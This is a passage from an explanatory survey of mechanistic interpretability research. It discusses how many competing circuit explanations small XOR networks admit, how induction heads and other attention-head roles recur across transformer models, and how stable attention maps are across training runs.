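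Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, where an interpretation assigns every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations. One neuron can fit several operations. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1, it computes "or" with a threshold of 0.5 and "and" with a threshold of 1.5.

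They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement the steps of each. To count as a match, the neurons had to pass patching tests, in which the output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. Even so, they found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

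These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit. But the two ways of building XOR are different algorithms, and both passed the tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would leave only one explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. It remains open whether large transformers trained on varied data have as many competing explanations as these small networks.

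### Roles that recur across models

Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on the circuits of particular models. Someone who examined a bracket model's values and feed-forward part along with its map could see that matched pairs cancel. The theorems limit what one can infer from an isolated part. A wider analysis can still leave several answers, as the XOR results show, but it rules out many that a single map would allow.

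The same roles also keep appearing in models with different architectures and training data, which would be unlikely if training produced a random one of the possible solutions. Induction heads are the best example. When Adler and colleagues repeated their survey of GPT-2 small on the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest induction head ranked third for deviation from average attention, and three more were in the top fifteen. Their method isn't designed to find induction heads, but it picked them out in both model families.

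The layers where these heads appear vary more. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds induction heads mostly in the early-middle layers of the models it covers. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model whose keys and values at each position all come from one compressed vector. The model had previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, but all five of its induction heads were in layer 12. The paper suggests the shared vector makes it efficient to have the induction heads in one layer.

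*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several ways two models can have the same mechanism. Their heads can have the same function, appear at the same depth, develop at the same time in training, or connect to other heads in the same way. Trott compared previous-token attention in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. This attention pattern emerged in all of the models after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the position of the heads varied considerably. He measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

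Trott suggests that induction recurs because looking for earlier occurrences of a token is a natural way to predict the next one. That reason applies less to task-specific roles, so the evidence from induction heads may not extend to them.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared maps without assigning roles to the heads. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-like model, most of them 50 times from different random starting points. For each head, they used cosine similarity to find the head with the most similar maps in the same layer of each of the other models. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Late layers matched better than middle ones.

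Similarity fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but part of the drop comes from the measure. If one head spreads its attention evenly over all available positions and another always attends to the first, their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. A similarity of 0.70 on a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that two heads do the same thing.

Differences between maps are also more informative than differences between raw weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different starting points learn the same features up to a rotation. A rotation U changes the residual stream vectors x_i to Ux_i and the query-key matrix M to UMU^T. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the rotations cancel in the scores, just as changes of basis in the queries and keys do, so two such models would have different weights but identical maps. When two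 models' maps differ, as the bracket models' maps did, the models route information differently, even if they give the same answers.
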